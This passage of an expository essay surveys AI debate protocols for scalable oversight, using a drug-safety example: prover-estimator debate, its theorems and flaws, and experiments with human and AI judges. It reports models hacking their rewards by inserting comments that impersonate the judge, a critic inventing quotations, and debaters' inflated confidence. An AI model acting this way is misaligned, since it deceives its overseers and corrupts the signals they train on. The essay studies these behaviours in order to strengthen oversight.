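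The protection fails if the system can store information anywhere the judge doesn't restore. A system with access to the internet or a shared disk could save notes there about her earlier questions and read them later.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. A small classifier stood in for the human. It guessed the digit from six pixels of an image at a time and was right 59.4% of the time. The computation determined whether the classifier would guess a particular digit for most of a large number of these six-pixel views. As the number of views rose from 256 to about 67 million, the judge needed only 74 to 80 of the classifier's answers, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. For the largest computations, the system being checked took about 60 times as long as the plain computation would have. The test looked up the classifier's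 answers in a table, so this overhead would be smaller if each answer took longer to produce.

The researchers selected 50 images for which the vote was not close, and they point out that the test doesn't show that realistic tasks are robust. They also concede that the protocol was unnecessary for this task, because the judge could have estimated the vote by sampling a similar number of views herself.

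### Whether posteriors are stable

You can't tell from a posterior alone how stable the argument for it is. Suppose 20 findings bear on whether the drug is safe, and they are independent given the answer. Each finding multiplies the odds of safety by a fixed factor if favourable and divides them by the same factor if not. The regulator wants to know whether the posterior exceeds 1/2.

| Favourable findings | Factor per finding | Prior odds that the drug is safe | Posterior | Errors that would bring it to 1/2 or less | ρ |
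|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 1.15 | even | 0.80 | 5 | 3 |
| 11 of 20 | 2 | even | 0.80 | 1 | 11 |
| 15 of 20 | 2 | 1 to 100 | 0.91 | 2 | 7.5 |

The first two rows have the same posterior, but the first argument is much more stable because it rests on many weak findings with a clear majority in favour. In the second row, changing two favourable findings to unfavourable ones would turn 0.8 into 0.2, so the two systems in the original dispute could disagree about only two of the 20 findings. The third row has the highest posterior but is less stable than the first, because a sceptical prior offsets most of the evidence.

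These figures depend on the findings being independent. If all 15 favourable findings came from one laboratory with contaminated samples, each subclaim of the form "this test found no liver damage" could be true while the conclusion was false. Bob could check every subclaim without finding an error, because the error is in the rule for combining them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* requires the rule to give the right answer whenever the subclaims' answers are right, and assumes that a person can easily verify this. To verify it for the drug, the person would have to know how the laboratories obtained their samples.

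Arguments about a formula network can be maximally fragile. Alice's claim that the posterior is 0 means that the formula F has no solution, and a single hidden solution would raise the posterior to 1/2. If F has 300 variables, she can split the possible settings in half 300 times. Each split has a ρ of only 2, but catching a lie could take about 2^300 debates. A judge who can run a thousand debates would have to reject this argument even when her claim is true. The protocol excludes obfuscated arguments by rejecting every argument this fragile, including honest ones.

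A dispute can also be stable for only one side. In the modified network with 300 variables, the posterior exceeds 1/2 if F has more than 2^30 solutions. Alice claimed that F has 2^32, and Bob claimed 2^28.

Alice argues that these 2^32 settings are solutions. At least three quarters of them would have to be wrong to overturn her conclusion, so her ρ is 4/3. Nobody could write out 2^300 answers, but the hashing test avoids the need to. Bob argues that nearly all of the 2^300 settings are not solutions. About 800 million mistakes among them would overturn his conclusion, so his ρ is about 10^81. This difference in ρ is why Alice had a workable test for her estimate and Bob did not.

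Stability therefore depends on both the structure of the model and how far the truth is from the threshold. If the regulator asks whether the risk of liver damage is above 5% and the true figure is 4.9%, almost any argument will be fragile. Leaving a gap between the two answers, as with the solvers, makes the arguments more stable.

### What the debater adds to random sampling

When a stable question depends on a single vote, debaters can save the judge work, but she can largely manage without them by taking a random sample herself. Suppose that thousands of studies bear on the drug, and she wants to know whether two thirds of them find it safe or at most half. She could find out with 99% reliability by judging about 200 random studies. If Alice marks the studies she claims are favourable and Bob samples only from those, 17 are enough.

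Alice's answers save the judge many more judgments when each subclaim needs its own argument. Whether a study is sound may depend on 99 questions about its methods, and each of those on 99 records. Suppose that at each of three levels, two thirds of the subclaims support a true claim and just under half support a false one. If the judge worked alone, following random paths down to individual records and counting the results, each level would shrink the difference between a true claim and a false one to about a sixth of its previous size. She would need more than 200,000 judgments this way, but only 293 if she used Alice's answers at every level to guide the sampling.

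Guan and colleagues also say that their protocol is needed for computations that process the human answers further or use earlier answers to choose later questions. Many drug investigations choose questions this way. An abnormal blood test leads to a question about the patient's other medicines, and the answer determines which records to examine next. A random sample of records chosen in advance would miss many relevant ones.

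### Exact steps and uncertain evidence

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* raises the hope that most fragile arguments are mathematical, while arguments from noisy evidence tend to be stable. If so, a future protocol could require Lean proofs for the mathematical subclaims and leave the rest to debate. A single error would ruin a proof, but a proof checker would catch it because it examines every step.

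A program could verify the exact calculation for the regulator's network whenever the network's structure makes one feasible, and people could judge the evidence behind the numbers in its tables. This would not help establish that a hard formula has no solution, because that claim may have no proof short enough to check.

A correct calculation can also magnify a small error in its inputs. Suppose 1 in 1,000 drugs of one type harms the liver, and all the harmful ones show a warning sign. If 0.1% of the harmless drugs also show the sign, a drug with the sign has a probability of about 0.5 of being harmful. If 1% of them do, the probability is only 0.09. Lean could confirm the arithmetic in both cases, but the two systems would still disagree about the false-alarm rate. The regulator could settle the rate with test results from about 1,000 harmless drugs, if she can find that many.

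## Disputes between estimates when nobody knows the answer

The sampling debate suits disputes in which one side knows the answer to every subclaim. But the two systems that gave 0.8 and 0.2 for the drug may both be guessing. If so, the regulator can't find out which figure is correct, but she can still ask which is the better estimate. To judge that, she needs a standard that doesn't refer to the true value.

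A good estimate of a posterior can be a value that the posterior itself cannot take. Suppose a system has seen many formula networks in which the evidence E occurred. In 70% of them the formula F had exactly one solution, and in the rest it had none. The system gets a new network in which E occurred and can't tell whether F has a solution. The posterior probability that A = 1 is 1/2 if F has a solution and 0 if it doesn't. The system's best estimate is therefore 0.7 × 1/2, or 0.35, although the true posterior must be either 1/2 or 0.

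### Coherence and bets against the reasoner

The traditional standard is coherence, which requires a set of probabilities to obey the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s defended it by pointing out that an incoherent reasoner will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.8 that the drug is safe and 0.3 that it isn't. It should be willing to pay 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the drug is safe, and 30 cents for one worth $1 if it isn't. Exactly one ticket pays, so the system spends $1.10 to get $1.

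The regulator can catch this mistake by asking related questions. But coherence doesn't help her choose between 0.8 and 0.2, because a system that gives 0.8 for "safe" and 0.2 for "not safe" is coherent, and so is one with the figures reversed. She also can't check a long list of probabilities for coherence. If a system gives probability 1 to each of the 1,000 clauses of a formula, those figures are coherent only if some setting of the variables satisfies every clause, and deciding whether such a setting exists is NP-hard.

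Full coherence is also impossible for any feasible reasoner, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain in *Logical Induction*. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does. The laws of probability then require a reasoner to be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Likewise, they would require a coherent system to know at once whether F has a solution, so the sensible estimate of 0.35 would violate them.

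Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the requirement by limiting who can place the bets. Each day, a reasoner sets prices between $0 and $1 for tickets that are each worth $1 if a particular logical statement is true, while a slow deductive process publishes theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking a limited amount. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) includes a theorem that, for any deductive process, some computable sequence of prices meets this criterion.

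If a reasoner kept paying 30 cents for tickets that pay $1 when a particular digit of π is a 7, a trader could profit by repeatedly selling it those tickets, because only about a tenth of them would pay out. A logical inductor's prices for tickets on late digits therefore settle near 10 cents, unless some efficient method predicts the digits.

A regulator with a long record of past estimates could act as the trader, for example by checking whether betting against the drug whenever the system gave more than 0.9 would have made money. But the criterion only constrains prices in the long run. A logical inductor still satisfies it if somebody changes its prices on any finite number of days, so a single estimate of 0.8 can never violate it. Garrabrant and colleagues consider their algorithm impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and has poor bounds on how fast the prices improve.

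### Estimates that presume independence

When mathematicians can't calculate a quantity, they often estimate it by treating events as independent until someone finds a connection. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrates this with twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln N)². Accounting for known connections between the two events, such as x + 2 being odd whenever x is an odd prime, raises this estimate by about 30%.

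The same reasoning gives a badly wrong answer for x and x + 1, because one of them is always even. Pointing this out overturns the estimate. The probabilities in such an argument therefore don't account for the chance that someone will later notice a connection.

Christiano and colleagues would like to turn this practice into a heuristic estimator, an efficient program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have:

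- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- A proof that a quantity is at least 0 keeps the estimate at or above 0.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
- It treats quantities as independent if no argument connects them.

In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. The simplest candidate treats every step of a logical circuit as independent. In their example, a circuit with three inputs returns 1 if exactly one of two intermediate values is 1. The candidate gives each intermediate value a 3/8 probability of being 1, and so estimates a probability of 30/64, or 0.47, that the circuit returns 1. The true probability is 2/8, or 0.25. The estimate is wrong because the two values share an input and so are not independent.

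The method can also go wrong on a formula network. Let F have 300 variables and 1,500 random clauses of three variables each. Each clause rules out an eighth of all settings, so if the clauses were independent, F would have 2^300 × (7/8)^1500 solutions, or about 2,100, and the posterior would be above 0.999. But random formulas with five clauses per variable almost never have a solution, so the true posterior is usually 0. The figure of 2,100 is the correct average over all such formulas, but it comes from rare formulas with enormous numbers of solutions.

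A judge could test an estimate of this type by asking for the argument behind it. Alice would say which events she treats as independent, and Bob would look for a connection she missed. The judge would only have to check that connection. This doesn't guarantee progress, because a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. Alice proves that one of them is +1, which raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, so her proof has made the estimate less accurate. Christiano and colleagues expect that anyone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some.

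*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. A regulator can apply a version of this requirement to a single dispute. If the first system estimates 0.8 but predicts that it will estimate 0.7 after the second system's next argument, it should already have lowered its estimate.

### Estimates that no test can tell from the truth

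Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, judge a predictor by whether anyone could tell its simulated outcomes from real ones. Let i be a case, o its real outcome, and o′ a simulated outcome drawn with the predicted probability. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable if, for every test T in a chosen class,

|P(T(i, o) = 1) − P(T(i, o′) = 1)| ≤ ε.

In their illustration, a medical board audits a program that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with either the real outcomes or simulated ones, and tries to work out which it has. Its task gets easier as it gains more access to the program:

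| What the board can use | How large the predictor must be to pass |
|---|---|
| Files and outcomes | About 1/ε² times the size of the tests |
| The program's prediction for each patient as well | The same |
| Queries to the program about any other patient | The size of the tests times q^(1/ε²) in the known construction, where q is the number of queries, up to a constant in the exponent |
| The program's code | Larger still; the bound can be doubly exponential in a power of 1/ε |

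The results in the first two rows hold no matter how complicated the real process is. In the third, the board can use the program's answers on easy cases to check the ones it gives on harder cases, so a program may have to solve the hard cases to pass. Dwork and colleagues prove that, under standard complexity assumptions, some processes have no efficient predictor that passes at this level. They conclude that auditors should be able to query risk-prediction programs, not just see a record of past predictions.

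An estimate that is always wrong can still meet this standard. In an earlier example, a system received a new formula network each day, whose posterior was equally often 0 or 1/2, and always answered 0.25. If some quick test recognises a sizeable share of the formulas that have solutions, the system fails, because A = 1 occurs only when the formula has a solution. If no test in the class can separate the two types, 0.25 passes, and nobody limited to those tests could show that it is wrong. Dwork and colleagues stress that passing doesn't mean being close to the truth. A system can learn an incorrect model that no efficient inspection would expose.

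An audit of this kind needs many cases with known outcomes, and the regulator has one drug whose safety nobody knows.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* applies the same idea to a debate, in which one debater tries to find fault with the other's probabilities. Alice, the prover, splits claims into subclaims and chooses which one to pursue. Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. The corrected version from July 2026 has d rounds of splitting, and ρ limits how strongly errors in subclaims can affect a conclusion. It works as follows:

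1. Alice answers the original question with yes or no, and Bob gives a probability for "yes". A random draw using Bob's probability produces a yes or a no. If it matches Alice's answer, she receives a small opening payment of 1/ρ^(d+1).
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
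4. A random draw from these probabilities picks one combination, and the agreed rule turns it into a verdict on the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she receives the verdict minus Bob's earlier figure, multiplied by the round's stake. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed, and if she said "about right", she receives nothing.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim. The stake is now ρ times as large.
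6. After d splits, a human judges the last subclaim, and this answer replaces the draw. The stake is now 1.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Step 4 tests whether Bob is consistent, and only step 6 compares him with human judgment.

To see why the stakes have to grow, suppose the drug is safe, and three subclaims support this, all of them true. The rule is a majority vote, for which ρ is 1.5, and there is only one split. Alice says the drug is safe. Bob can be honest and give probability 1, or he can give 0.2. If he gives 0.2, he then has to choose between telling the truth about the subclaims and keeping his figures consistent. To stay consistent with 0.2, he can't give each subclaim more than about 0.47. He does this by saying that all three are true with probability 0.2, and that otherwise exactly one is, chosen at random. Alice's average rewards are then:

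| | Bob is honest throughout | Bob says 0.2, then tells the truth | Bob says 0.2 and stays consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening payment | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| After the split | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| After the human's answer | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Total | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Staying consistent reduces Bob's error by a factor of 1.5, from 0.8 on the main claim to 0.53 on each subclaim. But the stake has grown by the same factor, so he gains nothing by postponing the truth, and both ways of lying leave him worse off than honesty would.

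### One false part in an unknown place

The protocol was designed for arguments like the one about the factors of N. Suppose Alice splits the range of possible factors into 1,000 intervals and claims that none contains a factor. In the original recursive debate, Bob would have to find the false subclaim, which neither debater can do.

Here he only has to spread his doubt across the subclaims. He gives the main claim a probability of 0 because a primality test has shown that N has factors. He then says that exactly one interval contains the smaller factor, and that each interval is equally likely to contain it. Every draw from these probabilities includes one false subclaim, so the verdict always agrees with his probability of 0, and Alice gains nothing from the consistency check.

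Next she picks an interval. Bob's probability that it contains no factor is 0.999. If she says this is too low, she gains 0.001 times the stake in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 times the stake in the remaining case. Her average gain is zero, as it is if she says "too high". If she splits the interval into another 1,000 parts, Bob gives each a one-in-a-million chance of containing the factor, and her average gain is still zero.

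Bob must account for how the subclaims are related. If he gave each interval a probability of 0.999 but treated them as independent, the draw would contain no factor 37% of the time. That would contradict his figure of 0 for the main claim, and Alice would gain 0.37 times the stake on average. The same mistake misled the person in the amplification example, but here Bob loses points for it even though nobody has found the factor.

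### What the theorems guarantee

Completeness covers the case where Alice is honest. It requires that she can answer every subclaim correctly and that her splits are stable. If each condition holds for all but a fraction γ of questions, then on all but a fraction 2γ of them she can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1), even against a Bob with unlimited computing power.

Soundness covers every strategy that Alice might use. For each one, there is a Bob, somewhat larger than Alice, who keeps her average score below

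(the fraction of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small margin. This holds even if her splits are unstable and nobody can answer the subclaims.

If nobody knows the answer to the question about the drug, only soundness applies, because completeness requires an Alice who does know. The protocol can stop Alice from winning with a bluff, but it can't establish the truth. Suppose F has 300 variables and no solution, and Alice claims that the posterior in its formula network is 0. She is right but has no stable argument. Half of all similar formulas have exactly one solution, so Bob gives her claim a probability of 0.5. Each time she splits the settings in half, Bob can divide the probability he gives to a solution evenly between the halves. After 300 splits a single setting is left, and Bob gives it a probability of about 10^−91 of being a solution. The human finds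 that it isn't one, but Alice gains practically nothing because Bob already expected that result.

Her average score on such questions is half the opening payment, less than an honest prover with a good argument would earn, so the regulator doesn't accept the claim. The regulator has learned only that Alice couldn't find fault with Bob's estimate, not that the claim is false or that 0.5 was the correct probability. Rejecting such claims makes the system less useful, since some are true, but it keeps a false claim from winning just because its flaw is too hard to find.

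All these scores are averages over a range of questions, so they don't settle an individual dispute. The theorem about training uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to a strategy and the other player chooses the best response. Alice has to lead because the proof constructs Bob from a fixed Alice. If the conditions for completeness hold on all but a small fraction ε of questions, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of all questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium of this type. With ε at 0.01, she could still be wrong about nearly 5% of drugs, possibly including this one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* removes the reliance on averages for the same class of problems, but still needs an Alice who knows the answers.

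*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against a nearly best response. Trainers need on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of rounds. If Bob had to pick subclaims at random, they would need on the order of q^d, where q is the number of subclaims per split. With ρ = 2, q = 10 and d = 6, ρ^d is 64 and q^d is a million.

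### The estimator exists, but nobody can build it this way

The bound on Bob's size is proportional to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question. At each step of his calculation, Bob may also consult a copy of Alice. The factor 2^(3q) comes from the need to consider every combination of answers to q subclaims. It is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. For the 99 subclaims in the earlier sampling example, it would be about 10^89. The theorem is therefore useful only when each split has a few parts, although the whole tree of subclaims can be large.

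The margin η adds to this because it must be small compared with 1/ρ^(d+1). If ρ is 4, there are three rounds, and η is 2% of the opening payment, 1/η² is already about 160 million.

The proof constructs Bob by repeated correction. He starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. If a test based on Alice's strategy can tell his probabilities from the true answers, he shifts them in the direction the test reveals. After a limited number of corrections, no such test succeeds. But each correction requires the true answers, which nobody can compute in a feasible time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* says that this algorithm "cannot be run".

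The theorem therefore shows that a good estimator of this size exists, but not how to find it. A similar process can, however, learn Dwork and colleagues' predictors from recorded outcomes. Training in debates might also produce a good Bob, because he loses points whenever Alice exposes an inconsistency or the human disagrees with him, but no one has proved that it would.

Bob's ability to consult Alice also matters for two systems from competing companies. When a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Geoffrey Irving replied that the two must have similar knowledge and abilities. He suggested giving Bob access to Alice's thoughts or context. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to hide things from him, and then the guarantee fails.

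### The error in the 2025 version

In the original protocol, which Brown-Cohen and Irving described in June 2025, Bob could make his probability for each subclaim depend on the answers already drawn for earlier subclaims, and these conditional probabilities carried over into the next round. The corrected version uses marginal probabilities, the overall probability of each subclaim whatever the answers to the others.

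Conditional probabilities can reward Alice even when she knows no more about N than Bob does. Suppose she claims that N has no factor in the lower half of the range and none in the upper half. Bob knows that exactly one half contains the smaller factor, and considers both equally likely. If the random draw puts the factor in the lower half, Bob must then be certain that the upper half contains no factor. But the draw is unrelated to the factor's true location, so there is still a 50% chance that it is in the upper half. Alice picks the upper half and says that Bob's probability of 1 is too high. She gains the full stake half of the time and never loses. If Bob gave his marginal probability instead, it would be 1/2 whatever the draw, and Alice could only break even on average.

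The repair made the estimator larger. For ten subclaims, the 2^(2q) term in the 2025 bound is about a million, and the corresponding term is now about a billion. But the corrected protocol also accepts arguments in which errors accumulate. The 2025 version required ρ to be below 1, so an error in the conclusion had to be smaller than the largest error in the subclaims. Barnes pointed out that this ruled out every such argument. Accepting them requires more debates and stakes that grow faster.

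### Barnes's objection

Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The difficulty had always been rejecting them without also rejecting honest arguments that are long and fragile, and Barnes didn't think the protocol solved the examples in *Debate update*.

Barnes saw two ways the problem might still go away. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because debaters can usually give a compact, stable argument for what they know. A model that learned to translate a language without example translations may be an exception, since it could know what a sentence means without having such an argument. Alternatively, a better protocol might recognise when the debaters could have found a flaw if there was one. They could find a flaw in the proof behind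 a primality test, for example, but not in a search through possible factors.

Irving agreed with Barnes and called for more experiments with human participants and for datasets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote UK AISI's safety case sketch, conceded less, suggesting that most people who knew about the problem had not realised that it threatened only completeness, and that they should change their minds significantly. Brown-Cohen and Irving write in their post that the paper leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

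Barnes's objection also applies to the corrected version. The honest claim that F has no solution and the dishonest claim that N has no factor both score too low to be accepted, and the regulator can't tell from the scores that one of them was true. The correction does mean that she no longer has to decide for herself which arguments look suspicious. She can rely on Bob's probabilities instead, provided that training has produced a good enough Bob.

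### Approximating the posterior directly

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It would generate many theories that could explain the observations, weight each by its posterior probability, and answer questions by averaging over them. Neural networks would learn to approximate these calculations, and more computing power should bring the answers closer to the true posterior. One proposed use is to block another AI's action if the estimated probability of harm is too high.

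For the drug, such a system would aim at the correct posterior, while Bob only needs figures that Alice can't fault. The hardness results apply to the system as to any other approximate reasoner, so it can't guarantee a small error for every model and every body of evidence. If it reported 0.8, the regulator would still need a way to judge how far to trust that figure.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* notes that its protocol lacks the Bayesian structure of Bengio and colleagues' proposal, and expresses hope that future work can combine the two approaches. For instance, a Scientist AI could take Bob's role and supply the probabilities, while Alice checked them for inconsistencies. The Scientist AI would need to treat the relationships between subclaims consistently, and Alice would need to know enough about the drug to notice when it didn't.

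## What experiments with judges and debaters have found

In most debate experiments, the debaters have information that the judge doesn't, usually a text the judge isn't allowed to read. The regulator has every record that the two systems have, but nobody can do the computation. She can therefore learn less from experiments on hidden texts than from experiments in which the judge sees the whole problem and can't solve it.

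### Judges who cannot read the text

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), two people read a science-fiction story and argued for opposing answers to a two-choice question about it. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. The judge hadn't read the story and saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In the baseline, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time.

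A marked quotation is a certificate, like a solution to the formula F, and the debaters needed to reveal only 3.5% of the average story. But there may be no such certificate to show that a posterior probability is low.

The judges also reported probabilities, which few debate experiments have scored. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. The consultancy judges would have done better to answer 50% and stop immediately, which scores −1. If the debate judges had reported 84% every time, matching their accuracy, they would have scored about −0.63, or −0.75 after the penalty for length. They scored lower because their probabilities were poorly calibrated, especially the high ones. When they were at least 95% sure in a debate, they were right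 88% of the time. These debates would therefore be less useful to a regulator who needs a probability than the 84% accuracy suggests.

With GPT-4 as the debater, judges were no more accurate in debate (78%) than in consultancy (80%). GPT-4 quoted less of the story and often repeated quotations. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that, with later models, judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters trained against copies of themselves. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* says this project used a calibrated judge because the AI judge in an earlier study had accepted consultants' answers about 90% of the time.

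Samuel Bowman, who worked on the 2023 experiment, described its limits in a talk that December, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023). He said a judge should be free to stay at 50–50 when neither side has made a full case. He also said this form of debate "is not going to go anywhere" if proving an answer means going through exponentially many cases. Proving that a formula with 300 variables has no solution would require this, unless somebody finds a shorter proof.

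### Judges who can see the whole problem

Debate helps less when the judge can see all the evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) contrasts two studies from 2024. Akbir Khan and others found that debate helped when the judge could not see the evidence. Zachary Kenton and others extended the work to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole task, and found weak effects or none. Debate's advantage on the reading questions also weakened when the judge could see the passage. Some of the earlier gain therefore probably came from finding evidence rather than checking arguments.

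Elasky and colleagues then ran their own test with visible tasks. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or to a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. A critic, played by the same model, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the baseline, the proposer argued for its answer without a critic. The researchers scored the judge's performance using macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

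| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Change in judge's score from adding a critic | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt | 98% |
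| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (could be chance) | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (could be chance) | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised its opinion. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. They also found that a single critique provided nearly all the benefit and that rebuttals rarely changed the verdict.

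This is closer to the regulator's situation, because the judge lacks skill and computation rather than documents. But one failing input is often enough to refute a wrong program, and a wrong puzzle rule can conflict with one of the example grids. The critic's advantage depended on finding such counterexamples. If the first system outputs 0.8 for a hard network and the second objects, the second may have no comparable evidence to point to, and may be no better than the regulator at recognising a wrong figure.

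The judge can also lack background knowledge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate facts about little-known technologies, such as supersonic airliners. Their five experiments tested 507 people, selected so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the accuracy of people who judged debates alone from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Consultancy made no significant difference.

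Weaker AI judges gained much less. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be chance. Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. In panels of similar judges, a minority that was right gave in more often than a minority that was wrong, even when the correct minority had been more confident. In diverse panels, the wrong minority gave in more often. Making the regulator's two systems talk until they agreed risked the correct one giving in to the other.

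### Training against a weaker judge

These studies tested debate as an aid to judging, but Irving and colleagues proposed it as a way to train models. The danger in training is reward hacking, where a model learns to get high scores from the judge without doing the task well. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The feedback came from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated.

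In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution and received a reward if the judge accepted it. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training she did this about 90% of the time. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while her rewards kept rising. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised each solution and won when Alice lost. Accuracy rose to 74.7% and stayed there. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap from the baseline's peak. The stability matters more than the 2-point gain, because developers who don't have the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

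Bob also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so the researchers had to cap them at 150 words. When they weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solutions. Adding a third turn, in which Alice replied to him, compensated for much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them.

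One of their side experiments bears on disputes between two estimates. They trained one version of Bob to classify Alice's solutions as right or wrong, which he learned to do accurately. Another version, which they rewarded for bringing the judge to the true verdict, improved slowly. A system can therefore recognise a correct answer and still be unable to convince a weaker judge of it. The experiment used mathematics problems with definite answers that the researchers could check. They left open-ended tasks for later work, and expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder for a judge to spot there.

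Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published its first results in 2026, used a substitute for training that takes less compute. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then studied what happens when each player submits the best of several attempts, as scored by a weaker judge. On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest reduced accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this effect. Choosing the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference. The main comparison used 28 problems, so small effects could easily have gone unnoticed.

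The two projects seem to disagree about whether the critic needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice did not improve on the baseline. Picking the best of 20 solutions puts far less pressure on a judge than a full training run does. Arcadia's team suggests that a stronger critic might start to matter once Alice has learned to beat a fixed one. At larger scale, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, developers have trained models for mathematical reasoning by having one model criticise a proof and another criticise the criticism.

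#### Training an estimator

Prover-estimator debate is the protocol closest to the dispute over the drug, because one player's only task is to give probabilities. Guan and Hou tried to train both players on reading questions, first using Llama models with 1 billion parameters and later ones with 3 and 8 billion. A larger model decided whether the final subclaims were true. The researchers trained the estimator to minimise its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false).

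Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, its Brier score fluctuated without a trend, and in a sample debate the estimator answered close to 0.5 at every level. The prover barely changed during training, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what the players can learn from this kind of training.

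The evidence for such a general conclusion is weak. Models this small struggle to split up a question about a long story at all, and the debates were too shallow to contain obfuscated arguments. The estimator also learned from labels for the subclaims, whereas in the theory it learns from losing points to the prover. Still, the failure was easy to see from the prover's average payoff, which stayed near or below zero. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* points out that developers can use this payoff to tell whether training has succeeded.

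### What arguing does to confidence

After the debate, the regulator might ask both systems how sure they now are. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, give a reason to distrust the answers. They ran 60 policy debates among ten language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After each of three speeches, every model privately stated its probability of winning.

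Exactly one side wins each debate, so the two debaters' estimates of their own chances of winning should add up to 100%, and the average over all debaters should be 50%. The average was 72.9% after the first speech and 83.3% after the last. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at 75% or higher. A bookmaker who sold bets to both sides at those odds would profit whichever side won (a Dutch book).

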